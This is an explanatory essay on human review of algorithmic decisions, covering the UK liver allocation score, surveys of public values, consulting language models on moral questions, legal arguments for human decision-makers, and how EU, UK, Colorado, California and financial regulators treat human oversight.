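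In the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, NHS Blood and Transplant said that such decisions are difficult and that the system is saving lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the old one. Giving a liver to whoever would die soonest is a respectable principle that many doctors would defend, but it is different from maximising years of life. The choice between the two seems to have followed from which data were available.

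Patients had little chance to challenge the score. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times*' account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out how it treated her age from an online calculator that a surgeon's team had built. There was no way to appeal against a score or for her doctors to override it.

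The first version also wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would outlive similar patients without cancer, so for three years those with cancer rarely received livers through it. NHS Blood and Transplant corrected the estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

Health officials later reviewed the whole scheme and consulted patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of charities asked for a formula that outsiders could examine. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed proposals in the draft recommendations to base priority on need, include quality of life, stop using age as an unadjusted factor and allow appeals. It also complained that changes agreed earlier had not been implemented for more than five years. In the meantime, some of its members had depended on livers from donors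 whose hearts had stopped, because transplant centres still choose who receives those. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

An early American proposal for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by the extra years a transplant would give them. This favoured the young, and older patients' advocates objected during public consultation. The compromise that took effect in 2014 offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of patients predicted to live longest after a transplant, and uses other rules for the rest. Narayanan and colleagues see this as a good example of public participation, but note that it took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

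### Weights that people can read and change

A formula would be easier to correct if its users could see and change the weights. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes this for humanitarian aid, where budgets have shrunk and software increasingly ranks the households that need help. His model scores each household on seven ethical criteria. People set the weights, can ask why a household ranks where it does, and can veto the result. The software can build a queue for people to review but is not allowed to reject anyone.

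The model is trained on people's choices between households and has eight sets of weights rather than one. Nowak avoids a single set because averaging the judgements of many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. For instance, if half the participants put families with small children first and half put disabled people first, a single average might favour a household with a little of each over the households that either half would choose.

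He tested the model on an invented population whose values he had set in advance, and it passed all sixteen of his checks. This shows that the method can recover values of the kind he set, but the model has not yet learned from any real person. He is keeping the seven criteria secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so nobody outside the project can yet debate whether they are the right ones. The ban on rejection also does not guarantee help. If the money runs out after 500 households, the 501st gets nothing, even though the software has placed it in a queue and not rejected it.

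The weights chosen for a score may not determine the final decisions. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, show that people who review a system's recommendations can prevent it from meeting its goals even if they are allowed to change only a few cases. Suppose an employment service has 100 training places for 1,000 jobseekers and wants half to go to women. If reviewers move ten places from women to men, they change only 2% of the decisions, but women now get 40 places. The reviewers may have had good reasons in each case, but they may not have known about the goal, so the researchers want agencies to explain it to them.

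### Asked again, or asked differently

All these methods depend on people having fairly settled values. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested this in 2024 by holding ten sessions over two weeks and asking participants the same questions about who should get a kidney. On the controversial questions, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice hard or took longer over it. Most answers were therefore stable, but the unstable ones were concentrated in the cases where people designing a formula most need guidance.

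Random changes of mind partly cancel out across a large group, as noise in factual estimates does, but the effects of wording don't, because they push many people the same way. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble, compared with 22% when it was described as leaving 400 people to die.

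The values people report can also depend on how they are asked, which a study using only one method would miss. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote her own points system, but to driving time when she chose between pairs of organisations, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She settled on the second version as more realistic. Another participant trusted only the rule he had written, although it predicted 76% of his choices and the computer's version predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and not from reactions to cases.

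The results of larger surveys can also depend on the options offered. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare the young, though much less strongly in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. But participants had to choose one side. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, participants mostly chose it. An engineer who saw only the first result could have mistaken a forced choice for people's considered opinion and built it into a car.

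People's values can still offer some guidance. A group that discusses its answers can notice that the wording of a question is influencing them, which is a reason to prefer deliberation to a single questionnaire.

### Which decisions people would give to a machine

In surveys, whether people want machines to decide at all depends heavily on the decision. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans called it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole, and 67% said the same of computer analysis of job interviews. In a later Pew survey, published in 2023, 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision, but only 41% opposed using it to review applications. In the same survey, 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way and 15% thought it would be worse, so many of those who objected must have had some reason other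 than a concern about unequal treatment.

Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People found the machines more acceptable when they only gave advice. Nearly all the food-donation participants were likewise glad that a dispatcher made the final decision. One said that a computer would never know that a particular recipient loved peaches and made peach pies.

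Dutch respondents in a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues were less wary. They worried about automated decisions in general, but often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as an expert's, or higher. Opinions about "AI" in the abstract may therefore be a poor guide to what people would accept from a particular hotline or hospital. Researchers also can't tell whether respondents would still want a human reviewer after learning that review made the decisions less accurate, unless they give respondents that information and ask again.

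### Asking a language model

Agencies may be tempted to consult a language model about values instead of surveying people, because the model can answer a thousand questions in the time it takes to recruit one participant. People can find its answers persuasive. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times*' ethics column.

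Closer comparisons in the same year found large differences between models and people. John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues gave several models the kind of kidney choices that earlier studies had put to the public. The models ranked the patients' characteristics very differently from people, and they rarely gave an undecided answer, even when a coin toss was an option. Training the models on a small number of human answers reduced both problems. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models were more biased than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and that rewording a question could reverse their advice. Consulting a model therefore does not avoid the problem of wording, and may make it worse. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may match people better.

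A model that matched survey answers perfectly would reproduce average opinion, including the parts that a court or hospital has reason to reject. Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found that most considered convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. By the threshold formula, a jury with those values should convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a legislature could change that standard, but a survey or a model that predicts its results could not.

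An average also leaves out the arguments behind people's answers. If a model had correctly predicted in 2015 that most of the public would approve of a five-year limit in the liver score, the patient group that objected would have looked like an unrepresentative minority. But the group had noticed what the limit would do to young patients, which most survey respondents would not have worked out.

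## Moral and legal reasons for requiring a human decision-maker

The patients who objected to the liver score's five-year limit also complained that they could not appeal. That complaint would have been reasonable even if the score had predicted survival perfectly. Several arguments for human decision-makers likewise concern how an institution should treat people, so proof that a machine predicts better would not refute them.

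*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play. Besides correcting the machine's mistakes, a person might give the reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility for it or slow it down. Someone who fills one role well may be useless in another. For example, a clerk with two minutes per file can delay a decision but can't explain it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price disagree about how much good algorithms do, but they agree that lawmakers should say which role they want a person to play.

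### Someone to answer for it

When an official makes a harmful decision, the person harmed can demand an explanation, complain to the official's superiors or sue. Nobody can discipline software, and if no person made the decision, each programmer, manager and clerk may be able to show that they did their own part properly, leaving the victim with nobody to blame. Requiring a named official to make each decision ensures that someone is answerable for it.

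Requiring a human decision-maker can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the operator protects the technology by taking the blame for failures they had little control over. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had a few minutes to make sense of an emergency for which years of automated flying had given them little practice. They made serious mistakes, but Elish thinks the automation had made those mistakes more likely.

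A child-welfare supervisor with 15 minutes for each referral is in a similar position. If a child dies after she closes the case, the file records the decision as hers and doesn't mention the people who chose the model and decided how many supervisors to employ.

The argument from accountability supports making people answer for whatever they control. A director who sets the threshold can answer for it, and in Australia those who approved income averaging most needed to answer for the false debts. But a director can't explain what went wrong in one family's case. If an investigator came to the door because the records mixed up two men with the same name, the family needs someone who will open the file and correct it, though that person need not have approved the visit beforehand.

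### A hearing and reasons

Courts have long held that an authority should hear a person before deciding against her. She may know that a record is wrong, and even if she has nothing new to say, listening to her shows respect. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional using the system. Ji thinks researchers should also ask whether the person being judged has the opportunity to understand and question the decision.

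Eric Loomis raised this issue in Wisconsin after a court convicted him in 2013 of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge cited COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the formula was a trade secret, and that he had a right to an individual sentence. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter on human review of algorithms, describes how the state's supreme court rejected both arguments. The court found it sufficient that outside studies had checked the tool's accuracy and that Loomis could see his own answers and scores. It accepted that a sentence might be unlawful if the score were "the determinative factor", but the judge had given other reasons and had been free to disagree with the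 tool.

The chapter argues that this freedom is of little use if the judge doesn't know what produced the score. COMPAS includes a question about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If a judge hears that a defendant is unemployed and doesn't know how far his high score already reflects that, she may count his unemployment twice, as federal probation officers perhaps did with drug problems.

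The argument that defendants are owed reasons is stronger against secret formulas than against automated decisions. With a points form, a defendant can see exactly why he scored 5, including the two points for missed court dates. A judge's stated reasons may be less reliable, because people often use fewer factors than they say they do. But a form can't account for the defendant's explanation, so if he says he missed court because he was in hospital, a person has to decide whether the points should stand.

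An agency can hold hearings after its decisions, and only for the people who contest them. Reviewing each of 1,000 decisions for three minutes takes 50 hours of staff time. If 50 people contest the result, the agency could instead give each of them an hour with someone who can change it, which is a better hearing for those 50. But many people with good grounds never appeal, because they are ill, don't know that a score exists or can't face the paperwork. Replacing routine review with appeals is fair only if people learn about the decision and can contest it easily, and it works badly for harms that can't be undone.

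### Exceptions to the rule

General rules go wrong in cases their makers did not foresee. Aristotle's remedy, which he called equity, was to correct the rule as its maker would have done had he known about the case. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant misses both because she is in a coma. The rule has no exception for comas, and no list of exceptions will ever be complete. An official with the power to depart from the rule can restore her payments.

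The official makes an exception for the woman in the coma because the rule is meant to stop people from ignoring the office, and she has not ignored it. This differs from the broken-leg case, where private information improves a prediction, because the woman may well miss her next appointment too.

Some people go further and object to judging anybody by statistics about others. *Supervising Automated Decisions* rejects this view, arguing that treating someone as an individual means considering the relevant facts about her, including facts she shares with others. A doctor does this when she puts an older patient on a ventilator because he is otherwise healthy and likely to survive. Similarly, during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments gave people with respiratory conditions priority for vaccination because the evidence showed that people with these conditions were in greater danger.

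The chapter does object to scores that burden people for things they could not avoid. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire from 2005, estimates how likely a patient is to misuse painkillers. It adds points for a family history of substance abuse and, for women only, for sexual abuse before adolescence. Its author intended it to show which patients needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse treatment to people in severe pain. A woman who was abused as a child could not have prevented it. A sympathetic doctor can make an exception for her, but the next patient may have a different doctor. Removing the question would help both women, even if it made the tool less accurate.

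That example also shows the problem with relying on discretion. Suppose 100 claimants have a good excuse that the rules do not list, and half the officials allow such excuses while the other half never do. About fifty claimants get their money back, and who they are depends on which official opened the file. These differences are not always random. In Virginia, judges were less likely to spare high-risk black defendants than similar white ones. But refusing all 100 would leave those fifty worse off and the others no better off, so consistency alone is a poor reason for abolishing exceptions.

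Agencies can keep much of the benefit of allowing exceptions, and avoid some of the unfairness, by recording each exception with its reason and applying it to everyone in the same position, as courts do with precedents. An official then has to consider an excuse such as a coma only the first time it comes up. Software can also help with unlisted excuses, because language models can now process a claimant's letter as written. An agency might let a model grant exceptions but have an official review every case it would refuse. A person would still have to decide what counts as a good excuse.

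### Review as cover for a bad tool

In the Loomis case, the court knew of studies suggesting that COMPAS might rate too many minority defendants as high-risk. It required a written warning to judges and relied on them to use the scores with care. Ben Green, who ran several of the laboratory experiments with Chen, thinks that requiring human oversight often makes faulty tools look safe and lets agencies adopt them without having to defend them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require.

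Crootof and colleagues describe a related mistake, which they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software handles unusual cases badly, adds a person who handles them well, and expects to get the strengths of both. But the combination has its own problems. The reviewer may stop paying attention because the software is usually right, and may not notice an unusual case that she could have handled by herself.

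A reviewer also cannot see some faults by looking at individual cases. Doctors use a score called MELD to judge how urgently patients need a new liver. *Supervising Automated Decisions* cites a study which found that women were 19% more likely to die on the waiting list than men with the same score. A doctor with one woman's file would have no reason to suspect this, because the difference shows up only when somebody compares many patients.

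Green wants agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both for public approval. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the design of the screen and the reviewer's working conditions. They take railways and nuclear reactors as models.

Green is right that a reviewer's presence is no evidence that a tool is good enough to use, but his argument does not show that reviewers are useless. In Dane County, the judge did better than the tool would have done alone. Green's demand for evidence also needs to apply to the unaided staff who would replace a rejected tool.

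### What European and British law counts as review

Laws on automated decisions have to specify how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them or when the person affected explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, that person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

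The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. European privacy regulators tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. Under SCHUFA's reading,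 an applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, hadn't made a decision to explain.

Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how people use it, whatever powers they have on paper. The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement with the score would not settle the question, just as the 95% figure did not settle it for the Spanish police. Oddly, the test also makes a more accurate score more likely to count as a decision, because lenders have more reason to follow it.

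The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The new articles permit most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Parliament has therefore moved the main protection from the original decision to the appeal. The articles do not define "meaningful", though they require organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can settle particular cases by regulation.

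Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that score people for jobs, credit or public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should be able to catch.

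Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate human oversight. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the Act focuses too much on the relationship between a system and one designated person. Professionals develop their judgement partly by asking colleagues, and Banks warns that they may ask less often once a score makes the answer seem certain. These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

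### Colorado's presumption

Colorado takes a stricter view of how a score affects the person who sees it. Its new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill. The governor signed it in May 2026, and the attorney general's office then asked for comments on what "materially influence" should mean, the law firm Ogletree reported. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) came out in draft in August, and the attorney general adopted a revised version on 19 November.

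*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2. If an employer reviews a tool's score, rank or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process", the law presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so.

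The rules give the example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The law still presumes that the scores influenced her. She can probably rebut this with evidence of her review, but she can't if she just hires the top name on a ranked list.

Putting the burden of proof on the employer makes sense because a rejected candidate can't know how long the manager spent on her file. The presumption also fits the laboratory evidence that a score can change people's thresholds as well as their estimates of risk, although scores seem to have hardly influenced admissions officers at one university. An employer whose staff decide before they see the scores would probably avoid the presumption.

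One less sensible kind of evidence that employers can offer is a decision that was "not consistent with" the tool's output. A firm could overrule a good score now and then just to have an example on record. Overrides by federal probation officers made risk ratings less accurate, even though the officers had to justify them in writing. Knowing whether a firm's overrides had turned out well would be more useful.

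If the law covers the tool, the employer has 30 days to tell a rejected candidate what part the tool played. The candidate can then ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without using AI, though someone else may have the job by then. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Staney reports that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The rules were not yet final in early December.

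California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's law are both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The law firm Littler explains that an employer can avoid the rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Littler adds that this kind of review may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants. Spending five minutes on each of 3,000 applications would take 250 hours.

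CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted Colorado to move closer to California's standard. It objected to the law covering every output that plays more than a trivial part in a decision, and asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority. That presumption would have restored the weakness in the word "solely", because a reviewer with formal authority may not use it.

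The table applies these laws to the two hiring managers in Colorado's example. The entries for European law are likely interpretations, since no court has ruled on these exact facts.

| | Interviews everyone and also sees the scores | Hires the top name without looking further |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not an automated decision | Probably an automated decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably meaningful human involvement | Automated, but usually allowed with safeguards |
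| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk system | High-risk system |
| Colorado | Presumed influence, which she can probably rebut | Covered |
| California | Outside the rules if she understands the scores and can depart from them | Covered |

The AI Act's classification is the same for both managers, because a system that profiles job applicants is high-risk however carefully people review its output. This avoids arguments about what the manager was thinking, but it also means that her employer can't get a lower-risk classification by reviewing carefully.

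### Financial regulators' doubts

In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported the views of officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across major economies. They considered human review of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text and other content. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they had the technology.

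In a consultation report the following month, the FSB listed the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight. The report also describes a bank whose fraud analysts now review detection rules instead of single cases. An AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes the rules. The analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect, but they don't check the thousands of warnings that the bank sends to customers every day. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the rules on card fraud. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, and the bank credits the agent with part of the fall.

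Much of the regulators' concern is about volume. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that having a person check every action by AI agents was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Some regulated firms had made a similar point at meetings that the Bank of England (2026) summarised, and suggested putting more effort into testing and monitoring how whole systems perform.

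These doubts are weaker for a decision about one loan applicant or one family, which a person has some chance of reviewing properly. Making someone responsible for a whole process also does little for a customer who wants to be heard. A bank may have an executive who is responsible for every fraud rule, but a customer whose card the bank has wrongly blocked still needs to reach somebody who can unblock it.
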